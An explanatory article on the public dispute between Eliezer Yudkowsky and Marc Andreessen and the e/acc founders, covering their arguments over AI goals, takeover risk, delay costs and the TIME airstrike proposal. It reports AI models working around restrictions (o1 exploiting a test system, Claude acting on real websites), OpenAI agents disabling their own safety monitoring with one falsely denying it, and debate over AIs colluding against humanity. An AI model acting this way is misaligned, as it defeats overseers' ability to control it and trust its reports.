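# Eliezer Yudkowsky's dispute with Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationists

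## Who the parties are and how the dispute began

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the effective accelerationists publicly disagree about whether AI much smarter than people would kill everyone, and so whether governments should stop its development or not interfere. They have argued since early 2023, mostly on Twitter (now X), in essays and on podcasts. Yudkowsky is the most prominent of those who expect disaster. His best-known opponents are Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos". Verdon co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), a movement that wants technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible.

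Two labels come up often in the dispute. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well kill or disempower humanity. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is the accelerationists' insult for anyone who wants AI development slowed, whether or not they expect a catastrophe.

### The three men

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's essay on the accelerationists in The New Atlantis. The following year he and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias. LessWrong grew out of it, and the "rationalists", an online community devoted to clear thinking, have argued about AI on that forum ever since. Asparouhova writes that people in the technology industry knew of this work and even paid for some of it, but more as a financier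 supports the arts than because they took it seriously. That changed in late 2022, when ChatGPT showed the public what AI could do and the dangers of AI, until then a niche worry, became a political issue.

Superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI introduction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, calls human extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. He therefore wants governments to halt the work everywhere.

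By 2022 he had largely given up hope that anyone would prevent this. On 1 April that year he posted that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its opening claim that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The alignment problem is how to make an AI want what its makers intend. Effective accelerationism appeared on Twitter a month later. Nothing ties its launch to that post in particular, but the post is typical of the mood that Verdon later said he was fighting.

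Andreessen became known in the 1990s as a co-founder of Netscape, whose browser brought much of the public onto the web. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, often written a16z, which now invests heavily in AI companies. Masnick and Bode point out on Techdirt, a blog openly hostile to Andreessen, that he has also sat for years on the board of Meta, which builds its own large AI models. He therefore has a financial stake in the outcome through both start-ups and Meta.

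Verdon, a Canadian, studied mathematics and physics at McGill and Waterloo, then worked at Google on quantum machine learning, the use of quantum computers to train models. In 2022 he co-founded Extropic, which designs a new kind of chip for running AI. The company had raised about $14 million in seed funding by the time of his interview with Reason, *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He said in the interview that Extropic also had a political purpose, which was to help artificial general intelligence arrive quickly and keep it out of the control of any single company or government.

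### A joke at the expense of effective altruism

The movement's name is a play on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and that came to count AI risk among its main causes. Verdon gave his fullest account of the name's origin in a live audio conversation on Twitter in March 2023. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* is a hand-typed transcript of that conversation ("pmarca" is Andreessen's Twitter name, and "bayeslord" is another pseudonymous founder of e/acc). Its wording is approximate, but the account is clear enough.

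Verdon and bayeslord met in Twitter audio rooms, where they talked at three or four in the morning to an audience of perhaps five to twenty people, usually about the meaning of life and where civilization was heading. They found that they shared a dislike of effective altruists, AI safety and what Verdon called "hall monitors". Because effective altruism was popular, they decided to "troll" effective altruists "a bit". Verdon thought that a third member of the group, "Zesty", had come up with the name. Over a month or two they wrote down what bayeslord described as beliefs that many people already held but had no word for.

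In May 2022 the Beff Jezos account announced the movement with the words "Introducing effective accelerationism". Verdon has since admitted to The New Atlantis that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". Some readers liked it, and others asked what it was. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who is also critical of the doomers, called the group "absolutely bonkers". On 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement in point form, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from the physics of how life arose.

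The founders kept their texts short. bayeslord said they were busy and didn't want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals". In hindsight, he thought this had helped, because critics had little to attack and sympathizers on Twitter could endorse the ideas and fill in the rest themselves. It also makes e/acc awkward to argue with, since two people who put the label on their profiles may agree on little beyond wanting faster technological progress.

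It is harder to tell how much of e/acc was a joke than either side tends to admit. By March 2023 its founders were giving several different, quite serious reasons for having started it. Bayeslord traced his alarm to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he read as recommending worldwide surveillance and world government. Bostrom argued only that if some future technology made mass destruction easy, little short of those measures could prevent it. Bayeslord added that Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire who funded effective altruist causes until his exchange collapsed in November 2022, had seemed to be gathering the political power to push things in that direction. Verdon described e/acc at one point as a revolt by talented engineers whom big companies were crushing with bureaucracy, and at another as a cure for despair. All of these accounts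 include a dislike of AI safety, but it would be unwise to rely on any one of them, because the founders gave them to a sympathetic audience after the movement had gained a following.

Verdon argued in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* that engineers should work on culture as well as technology. If they ignore culture, he said, other people will shape it, and culture determines which technology people buy and vote for. He dates the second of the movement's founding blog posts to about the time he was starting his chip company, and he saw the movement and the company as parts of one project.

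### Andreessen joins in

The conversation between Andreessen and the founders took place around 3 March 2023. The transcript is undated, so the date is inferred from what the speakers say. The host, Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, mentions that an AI model's weights had reached BitTorrent that day. The group then discusses the leak of LLaMA, Meta's language model, which happened at the start of March. Yudkowsky was not among the speakers.

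Verdon said one reason e/acc began was that clever friends of his with a lot to contribute had become "completely doomerpilled because they read too much lesswrong or yud" (Yudkowsky). He also said he had heard of suicides, but gave no names or details. The remark is hearsay, though it helps explain why he argued so heatedly. He responded by designing "a viral ideology of positivity", a culture whose members would encourage one another to build things.

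Andreessen was more careful about joining than his later reputation suggests. He said he was not sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist, and called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist" instead. Accelerationism is an older idea, associated above all with the British philosopher Nick Land, and many of its adherents on the left and right have wanted to speed up capitalism in order to break something. Andreessen wanted growth because he thinks growth is good. He argued that the main problem since the 1970s has been stagnation rather than too much change. In his view, slow growth deprives people of gains in welfare and also harms politics, because groups that cannot all get richer start fighting over shares. He therefore wanted to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". When he asked Verdon whether that was e/acc, Verdon replied, "Nailed it."

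None of this reasoning is specific to AI. A person could accept all of it, as many economists would, and still think that one technology was an exception. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence is such an exception, so this evidence suggests that he and Andreessen began from different questions.

The conversation turned to AI safety, and to Yudkowsky by name. Masad asked the others to imagine Yudkowsky as president of the European Union, running an international AI safety program, and to say how the world might have prevented it. Andreessen had just told the story of Lenin, a fringe writer in exile until a government found a use for him, and had drawn the moral "beware of scribblers". The speakers also worried about proposals to license the training of AI models and to control the sale of the chips that train them. Bayeslord thought chips were the most fragile point in the chain. Verdon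 said he wanted AI to run on "completely different substrates", free of the existing supply chain. Probably few listeners knew that the man behind the account had a company working on this.

Others on the accelerationists' side of the technology world were already uneasy about the tone. The New Atlantis recounts another Twitter conversation that month in which the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out", and warned that they were driving nonprofits to demand regulation.

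### From the TIME article to the book

Less than four weeks later, Yudkowsky published the article for which accelerationists most often attack him. The main events from then on were as follows.

- 29 March 2023: TIME publishes Yudkowsky's "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had just asked laboratories for a six-month pause on systems stronger than GPT-4. Yudkowsky had declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little.
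- 6 June 2023: Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that treats fear of AI as a moral panic. A week earlier the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 16 October 2023: Andreessen follows with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a broader creed of growth and markets. It names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints".
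- 1 December 2023: Forbes names Verdon as the man behind Beff Jezos.
- 16 September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

By the summer of 2023 the dispute had spread beyond a forum and a few anonymous accounts. The heads of the leading laboratories had publicly endorsed a version of Yudkowsky's worry about AI, and Andreessen, one of the most powerful investors in Silicon Valley, had written against it at length. He and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, were adding "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*.

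Forbes identified Verdon partly through a comparison of his voice with recordings of Beff Jezos, done by a media forensics center at the University of Colorado Denver. The magazine said it was acting in the public interest, while people who objected called it doxing, the publication of someone's private identity. The next day Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his own name, and before the month was out he spent an episode of Lex Fridman's popular podcast explaining his views. The unmasking mattered to the argument because readers could now see that Beff Jezos had a stake in it, as the founder of a company that would gain if the world bought much more AI hardware.

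The book took Yudkowsky's case to general readers. Four days before it was published, he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening." The book immediately became a bestseller and was praised by people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

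### Where they stand in late 2026

Yudkowsky has not softened his position. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares (as "So8res") and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which opens by celebrating "still being alive and fighting". They see the year's events as movement toward the outcome the book describes. Those events included an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state and OpenAI agents that got loose on the internet and broke into other companies' systems.

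Andreessen has moved from essays to politics. In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, and the same month the two men endorsed Donald Trump. Since then their firm has helped launch a $100 million super PAC, which can spend without limit on American elections, and has successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Former partners have taken government posts. This account of the firm's political activity comes from *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), published by a watchdog group that campaigns against the firm's influence, but these are public acts, and the group's hostility shows mainly in what it says about the firm's investments. The firm raised a further fund in August, according to *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots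 and more* (Deutscher, 2026).

Verdon's work still centers on his chip, which Extropic was still developing in 2025. The chip uses probabilistic bits, which flip between 0 and 1 at controllable odds, whereas an ordinary bit holds one value. His politics have changed more visibly. Early on, he said the old culture war between left and right was over, and e/acc's followers split about evenly between the two in an informal Twitter poll. By November 2026, he was attacking the Democratic Party in his posts.

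## Andreessen's case that AI is no threat, and Yudkowsky's answer

Andreessen wrote "Why AI Will Save the World" with politicians in mind. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he was responding to what he called a "hysterical freakout" about AI that had arrived in Washington. Much of the essay is about his opponents' motives, but Andreessen accepts that impugning their motives doesn't refute them, and he also argues about AI itself.

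### The argument of the essay

Andreessen (2023) begins *Why AI Will Save the World* by arguing that smarter people tend to do better in almost every part of life, from school and work to health and raising children, and that intelligence gave humanity its science, medicine and art. AI, he argues, would give everyone more intelligence. Each child would have an endlessly patient tutor, and each scientist and political leader an assistant. His firm's page for a follow-up conversation, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), repeats the essay's summary that AI can "make everything we care about better".

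Yudkowsky largely agrees that intelligence is powerful, since his own fear of AI depends on it. But Andreessen's evidence is about people using their own intelligence for their own ends. It applies to AI only if the AI's intelligence also serves people's ends, so the benefits Andreessen promises depend on his claim that people will stay in control.

He defends that claim by contrasting AI with animals. Animals fight to survive because natural selection weeded out those that didn't. Software didn't go through that process; it is "math – code – computers" that people build, own and control. He therefore thinks that expecting AI to form a motive for killing us is a category error, the mistake of attributing to a thing a property that things of its kind can't have. AI isn't alive, he writes, so "it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", and it won't come alive any more than a toaster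 will. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) still describes AI as best understood as code.

Andreessen put the point better when he answered critics on *EP 50* of Aarthi and Sriram's podcast. He said that sophisticated intentions are not the same as sophisticated capabilities. In this version, he accepts that AI may become extremely capable and denies only that capability brings motives with it. This is also a fair reply to films in which a machine becomes conscious and resents its makers.

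In margin notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate" early on but later says AI is only code and can't want anything. If training can make an AI reliably act with compassion, it could presumably make one reliably act in other ways.

### How code could come to have goals

Searches found no June 2023 post in which Yudkowsky answers the essay directly, though one may exist. Readers must piece his answer together from the TIME article, which came out ten weeks before the essay, and from what he said and wrote later. The fullest version is in his 2025 book with Soares.

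When Yudkowsky says that an AI has a goal, he means that it steers toward some outcome and tries another route if one is blocked. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, and it defends its queen without feeling anything about the queen.

The book's argument starts from how developers make modern AI. They write the training program, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model acts. Those rules come from a procedure called gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of the model's billions or trillions of numbers would have affected its predictions on a batch of text. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly and moves on to the next batch. The owners end up with a file that they can copy or delete but can't read the way a programmer reads code.

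In later stages of training, developers give the model tasks and reinforce whatever succeeds. On hard tasks, models succeed by persisting and finding ways past obstacles, so training strengthens those habits whether or not anyone asked for them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a hacking exercise, testers told it to retrieve a hidden file from a server, but the server had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system, used it to start the server, and got the file, without needing a survival instinct or an inner life.

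The next step in the argument is that training may produce goals the developers didn't intend. The book compares this to human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, and one result was a taste for sugar, which used to be a good guide to nourishing food. Their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories, which someone who had seen only the training would hardly have predicted.

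Andreessen could reply that this proves his point, because AI did not evolve. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, discusses this difference. Natural selection could gain only a handful of bits of information per generation, and it had to store everything in about 750 megabytes of DNA. Gradient descent is far less constrained, and its richer signal might seem able to instill the goals developers want much more exactly than genes could. Yudkowsky answers that developers can reward only what they see a model do, and many different goals would produce the same good behavior during training.

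The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that an AI with unintended goals does not need malice to harm people. In the TIME article, he wrote that such an AI "does not love you, nor does it hate you", and that people are made of atoms it can use for something else. It would also have a reason to get people out of the way, because they might switch it off or build a rival.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require AI to be alive, so Andreessen's toaster comparison doesn't refute it. Its last step is easier to dispute. A critic can agree that training produces goals somewhat different from the ones the developers wanted, and still doubt that those goals would leave no room for people. Yudkowsky thinks almost any goal would leave no room if something much smarter than us pursued it hard enough. Andreessen doesn't address this in his essay, because he stops at the claim that AI can't have goals.

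### Patel's rebuttal

The best-known direct reply to the essay came from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year. Patel makes his own arguments and is much less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky.

Patel pointed out that disasters can happen without anyone wanting them. The engineers who built the Chernobyl power plant did not want a meltdown. He also used the Wuhan Institute of Virology as an example, which is weaker because nobody has established that Covid came from there. He objected to treating AI as one more tool when it is "potentially more powerful than any human". The essay uses the race with China as a reason for speed, but Patel argued that if China won, much of the harm would come from its neglect of alignment. If so, the case for racing depends partly on a danger that Andreessen had dismissed.

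Some of Patel's readers defended Andreessen. One said that the essay predicts only better-equipped humans, not a superhuman mind, and another that imagining such a program doesn't show that anybody can build it. Andreessen could not easily use that defense himself, because four months later he wrote in his manifesto that an "intelligence takeoff" was coming that would carry human capabilities to "unimagined heights". Another reader thought Patel had his argument about China backwards, because a government that insists on political obedience has strong reason to make its AI obey. Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter over his criticism, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, so the two never debated it.

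### The debate with George Hotz

Yudkowsky did argue at length with another opponent, George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and later founded a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They debated live for 90 minutes on 15 August 2023, with Patel as moderator, according to Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023). The most detailed account is *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate*, notes by a viewer who mostly sides with Yudkowsky.

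Hotz gave up Andreessen's main claim at the start. He accepted that an AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent mind might have almost any goal, but he disputed how fast it would improve. He said an AI on a server farm would not suddenly become clever enough to kill everyone with tiny machines, and that anyone who thought it would needed to show him extraordinary evidence.

Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in the size of the gap between AI and people, however long it takes to open. Hotz kept returning to timing, which matters because people would have time to solve alignment if superintelligence is decades off, and because governments will want a date before they act. Yudkowsky laughed at the idea that people would use the time to solve alignment, saying he had seen the people working on it and they were not going to succeed.

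Hotz and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether people could compete with AI by working together. Hotz said that companies and governments are already superintelligent. Yudkowsky said they aren't, because an outsider can often see their mistakes, and no crowd of humans, however well practiced, could beat the chess program Stockfish. He compared people to planets, AIs that help us to moons, and other AIs to suns, each of which would outweigh any number of planets and moons.

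Near the end, Hotz and Yudkowsky reached what Hotz called the whole crux, whether AIs would cooperate with one another against humanity. Hotz thought they would be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He said AIs made of billions of unreadable numbers could never prove to each other that they would keep a bargain, so they would go on fighting among themselves. Yudkowsky answered that they would have an enormous incentive to find a way to make bargains binding, and would be clever enough to find one.

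Some theory supports Yudkowsky. Logicians have designed programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate too, and two such programs do cooperate. But in the discussion under *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate*, skeptics objected that in practice neither program can be sure that the code it has read is the code the other is running. Hotz was therefore too quick to call cooperation impossible, though no working system justified Yudkowsky's level of confidence.

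The question may matter less than Hotz supposed. He ended by picturing superintelligent AIs that fight each other over resources while humans carry on, and said he was fine with that. He thought an AI would go after Jupiter before it bothered with him. Patel asked what would happen once the AIs had used up the rest of the solar system, and Hotz said that was a problem for future generations. Andreessen probably wouldn't welcome this defense, since nobody in it controls the AIs.

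### Whether anyone can test the prediction

Andreessen also calls the case for doom unscientific. He asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know a danger zone was near. He complains that the only answer he gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

This is a better objection than the one about toasters. Yudkowsky admitted to Hotz that he finds the timing and order of AI's abilities much harder to predict than the endpoint, so he can't say at what point AI becomes dangerous. No one can safely test the endpoint either. He argued in TIME that people usually get hard engineering right by failing first, and that here the first serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it. If that is true, it is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make his prediction more likely.

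The steps leading to the prediction are easier to check. Researchers can look for AIs that get around limits without being told to, or that behave better when they seem to know they are being watched. They can also test whether fixes that work on today's models still work on stronger ones. If several generations of much more capable agents stayed within their instructions after ordinary training, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals can be tested the same way if "goal" describes behavior. If it means a conscious wish, he may well be right, but then the claim has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

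### What a delay would cost

Andreessen went further that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), adding a moral argument against slowing AI to the case he had made in June. He says AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, from car crashes to pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". He also takes up the idea of the "techno-capital machine", which treats markets and technology as one self-improving system, and insists that the machine "works for us".

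Andreessen cites nuclear power as a precedent. He told Aarthi and Sriram that fear of nuclear weapons shelved the technology for 50 years, which he considers a moral mistake as well as an economic one. Yudkowsky agrees with him more on this than their dispute suggests. He told Hotz that growth in most things is great, but made exceptions for weapons, viruses and computer chips that get out of hand.

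Whether delaying AI would save lives depends on how much the delay reduces the chance of extinction. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year out of roughly 8 billion, so 0.75% of everyone alive would die during a year's delay, while extinction would kill everyone. Counting only people alive now, the delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold drops to 0.075 points.

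A longer delay is justified only if it prevents more expected deaths. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5%, and thinks a pause would remove all of it, should accept a pause of between six and seven years at most. Yudkowsky, who regards extinction as the expected outcome, could accept many decades. Andreessen is right that people would die because of a delay, but whether the delay is justified depends on how likely extinction is, and the manifesto gives no estimate of that. Calling the deaths "murder" doesn't strengthen his case either. If people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, then those who rush it are also responsible for the extinction risk they add, and each extra percentage point of that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

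The sum leaves out everyone who would be born later, which makes extinction look far less bad than it would be. It counts all deaths equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would also kill the young. It also leaves out two arguments against a halt: AI might relieve poverty and illness without saving a life, and enforcing a ban could lead to war. The sum depends on delay lowering the risk, which wouldn't happen if researchers wasted the time or another country carried on. A halt needn't cover all AI. In TIME, Yudkowsky said he might exempt AIs trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

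### The evidence from 2026

Andreessen's optimism about what AI could do has held up well. AI systems have now proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and many scientists use them every day. This supports his forecast of scientific breakthroughs more than his forecast of lives saved, which will take longer to judge. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) discusses his view that the largest effects are still ahead and that regulation and lack of infrastructure are holding them back.

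The same progress makes it harder to treat superintelligence as science fiction, so it also supports one of Yudkowsky's premises. Andreessen has lately relied on a different argument. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because a world of eight billion people is messy. Hotz made a similar argument about timing, and Yudkowsky's reply to him applies here too.

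Andreessen's claim that AI is "controlled by people" has held up less well. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the middle of that month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later OpenAI described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but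 that it had no satisfying explanation.

These agents looked for ways around the rules that stopped them, much as o1 had in 2024. Andreessen could object that software has always had bugs, but ordinary bugs don't do this. The agents' behavior fits Yudkowsky's account of what training strengthens, and it shows that someone can own an AI without controlling what it does.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that extinction is likely. Most of the agents seem to have been overdoing a task someone had given them rather than pursuing a lasting aim of their own against human interests. Anthropic called the effects of its incidents minimal and responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. Yudkowsky's prediction is about an AI that people could no longer cut off in this way.

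## The charges of cult, self-interest and violence

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen attacked the people who fear AI as well as their reasoning. He said he wouldn't normally question anyone's motives, but that their position was extreme and unscientific enough to justify an exception. He charged that worry about AI had become an apocalyptic cult, that sincere worriers were giving cover to companies that would profit from regulation, and that the movement was already calling for violence.

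### Lenin and the apocalypse

Some of this was older than the essay. In the March 2023 audio conversation, before Yudkowsky's TIME article, Masad reminded Andreessen that he had been comparing AI-safety writers to Lenin, and Andreessen then told his story about Lenin. In the diyhpl.us transcript, he stresses that Lenin had a complete theory of what was wrong with Russia. When the First World War had worn the country down, the German government gave Lenin money and sent him home on a sealed train. Andreessen was therefore warning about governments as well as writers. He named the European Union as a power that might take up such ideas, because its regulations already included the precautionary principle, which presumes that new things are harmful.

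The comparison explains how a fringe idea can gain power, but it applies equally to one that is true. Yudkowsky has since had some influence on politicians. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalls telling the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centers that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added limits on exporting AI chips, and he was amazed that his words might have had any effect. Andreessen, who published a creed of his own, has had more influence, and former partners of his firm have gone to work in government.

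To make the cult charge, Andreessen first cited California's history of cults, including the Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate, both of which ended in mass death. He then quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming upheaval that will change everything, and added AI equivalents in brackets. He identified the upheaval as the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that believers think can change the world as bans and airstrikes.

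The definition fits loosely on one important point. Millenarians usually expect the faithful to survive and be rewarded, whereas Yudkowsky expects to die with everyone else if someone builds superintelligence, so Andreessen had to add that believers might at least be "acknowledged to have been correct all along". Parts of the definition also fit Andreessen. In the same essay he imagines AI leading to a "material utopia" that neither Adam Smith nor Karl Marx dared dream of, and his manifesto lists patron saints.

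Alan Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, objected in his margin notes that calling people a cult doesn't settle whether it will. The charge does bear on how far to trust believers. If people in a close-knit community expect doom mainly because their friends do, a hundred believers are little better evidence than one. Andreessen does give some evidence for the charge, a link to a LessWrong post about one person's experience at and around MIRI.

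That discount applies only to people inside the community, though. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or more. Few of them can belong to Yudkowsky's circle. They are also far less certain than he is, so the survey is much stronger evidence for taking the danger seriously than for his forecast.

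### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen makes the charge of self-interest using a phrase from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers." During Prohibition, many devout Christians supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally. Andreessen's Baptists are people who truly believe AI is dangerous ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and his bootleggers are chief executives whose companies would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals.

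Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win. His precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 partly to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger.

Andreessen accepts that Baptists may be sincere and even right, but says they still give cover to bootleggers. His argument is therefore a prediction about which rules will pass. It deserves to be taken seriously because large companies have the lawyers and technical staff to shape rules and comply with them.

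Andreessen weakens his argument by suggesting that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. Jacobs followed one of the links offered as evidence and found a Stanford project that reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Andreessen also suspects that people who build AI while warning about it are boasting. He compares them to Robert Oppenheimer, because John von Neumann thought Oppenheimer's guilt about the atomic bomb was a way of claiming credit for it.

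Alexander answers that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He adds that experts without ties to big companies are just as worried. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell their products. It is weaker evidence against the prediction about rules, because an executive who sincerely believes in the danger can still favor rules that suit the company.

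Yudkowsky's own proposal would suit none of them. He wants the specialized chips that train and run large AIs gathered into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, and he wants a law against making AI more capable. A company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for a law that ended its main business. The bootlegger theory therefore explains support for licensing much better than support for a halt.

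The comparison to Baptists and bootleggers also applies to Andreessen himself. Accelerationists who sincerely want faster progress could be the Baptists of deregulation, and his firm, which invests in the start-ups he wants to protect, could be the bootlegger. A financial interest doesn't refute a person's arguments, whether that interest is Andreessen's investments or a safety researcher's salary.

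### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

When Andreessen wrote of extreme restrictions such as airstrikes, he linked to the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. In it, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down the large clusters of chips that train the most powerful AIs, cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. The limits would bind everyone, including governments and militaries. Countries would agree on them immediately and track every such chip sold.

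In the disputed sentence of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement builds a computing cluster, other countries should fear a broken moratorium more than a war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A few lines later, he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He said nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

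Andreessen turned this into a demand for restrictions "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He also included "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" in his definition of the cult, though Yudkowsky had not proposed such strikes. Yudkowsky has since said that a conventional missile would be enough, and that he considers the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs of the postwar era. He also complains that some accelerationists attribute to him the phrase "bombing datacenters", which he never used. The misquotation leaves out the treaty and the governments, which makes an act of war between states sound like advice to an individual bomber.

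Yudkowsky has never denied that his plan relies on force. The forum comment *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces his Twitter reply to the charge, in which he said George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to acknowledge that politics rests on force. Orwell thought euphemisms let brutal policies win support without anyone having to justify the harm they do.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* contains Yudkowsky's fullest explanation of how state force differs from violence by individuals. He argues that people can learn what the law forbids and avoid punishment, as nearly everyone does by paying taxes, but they can't learn the rules of every angry stranger. He wants AI developers to face only force that they can predict and avoid. He writes that he mentioned airstrikes because countries must be willing to enforce a treaty, and because wars often start when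 one government fails to see what another will fight over.

This distinction works well inside a country with functioning courts, but less well between countries. A government that never signed the treaty hasn't accepted the law, and bombing its data center would ordinarily be an act of war, however clear the warning. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he doesn't think would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a great many people could die if he is wrong.

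Andreessen is therefore right that the policy might require large-scale violence, but that doesn't show that its supporters are in a cult. Governments have used force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and people can argue for or against such attacks on ordinary grounds.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Andreessen made another argument about violence before the TIME article appeared. In the March 2023 conversation, he asked what might make the dispute physically violent and brought up Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Andreessen was young and prominent in technology during the bombings. According to the account on diyhpl.us, he considered himself an obvious target and has not opened physical mail since. He then asked what people would do if they literally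 believed the world was ending, and answered, "You would do anything."

Three years later, something like this seemed to happen. Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, setting a gate alight but injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he allegedly told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officials said they found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction". In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing and, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), new details emerged about his mental health.

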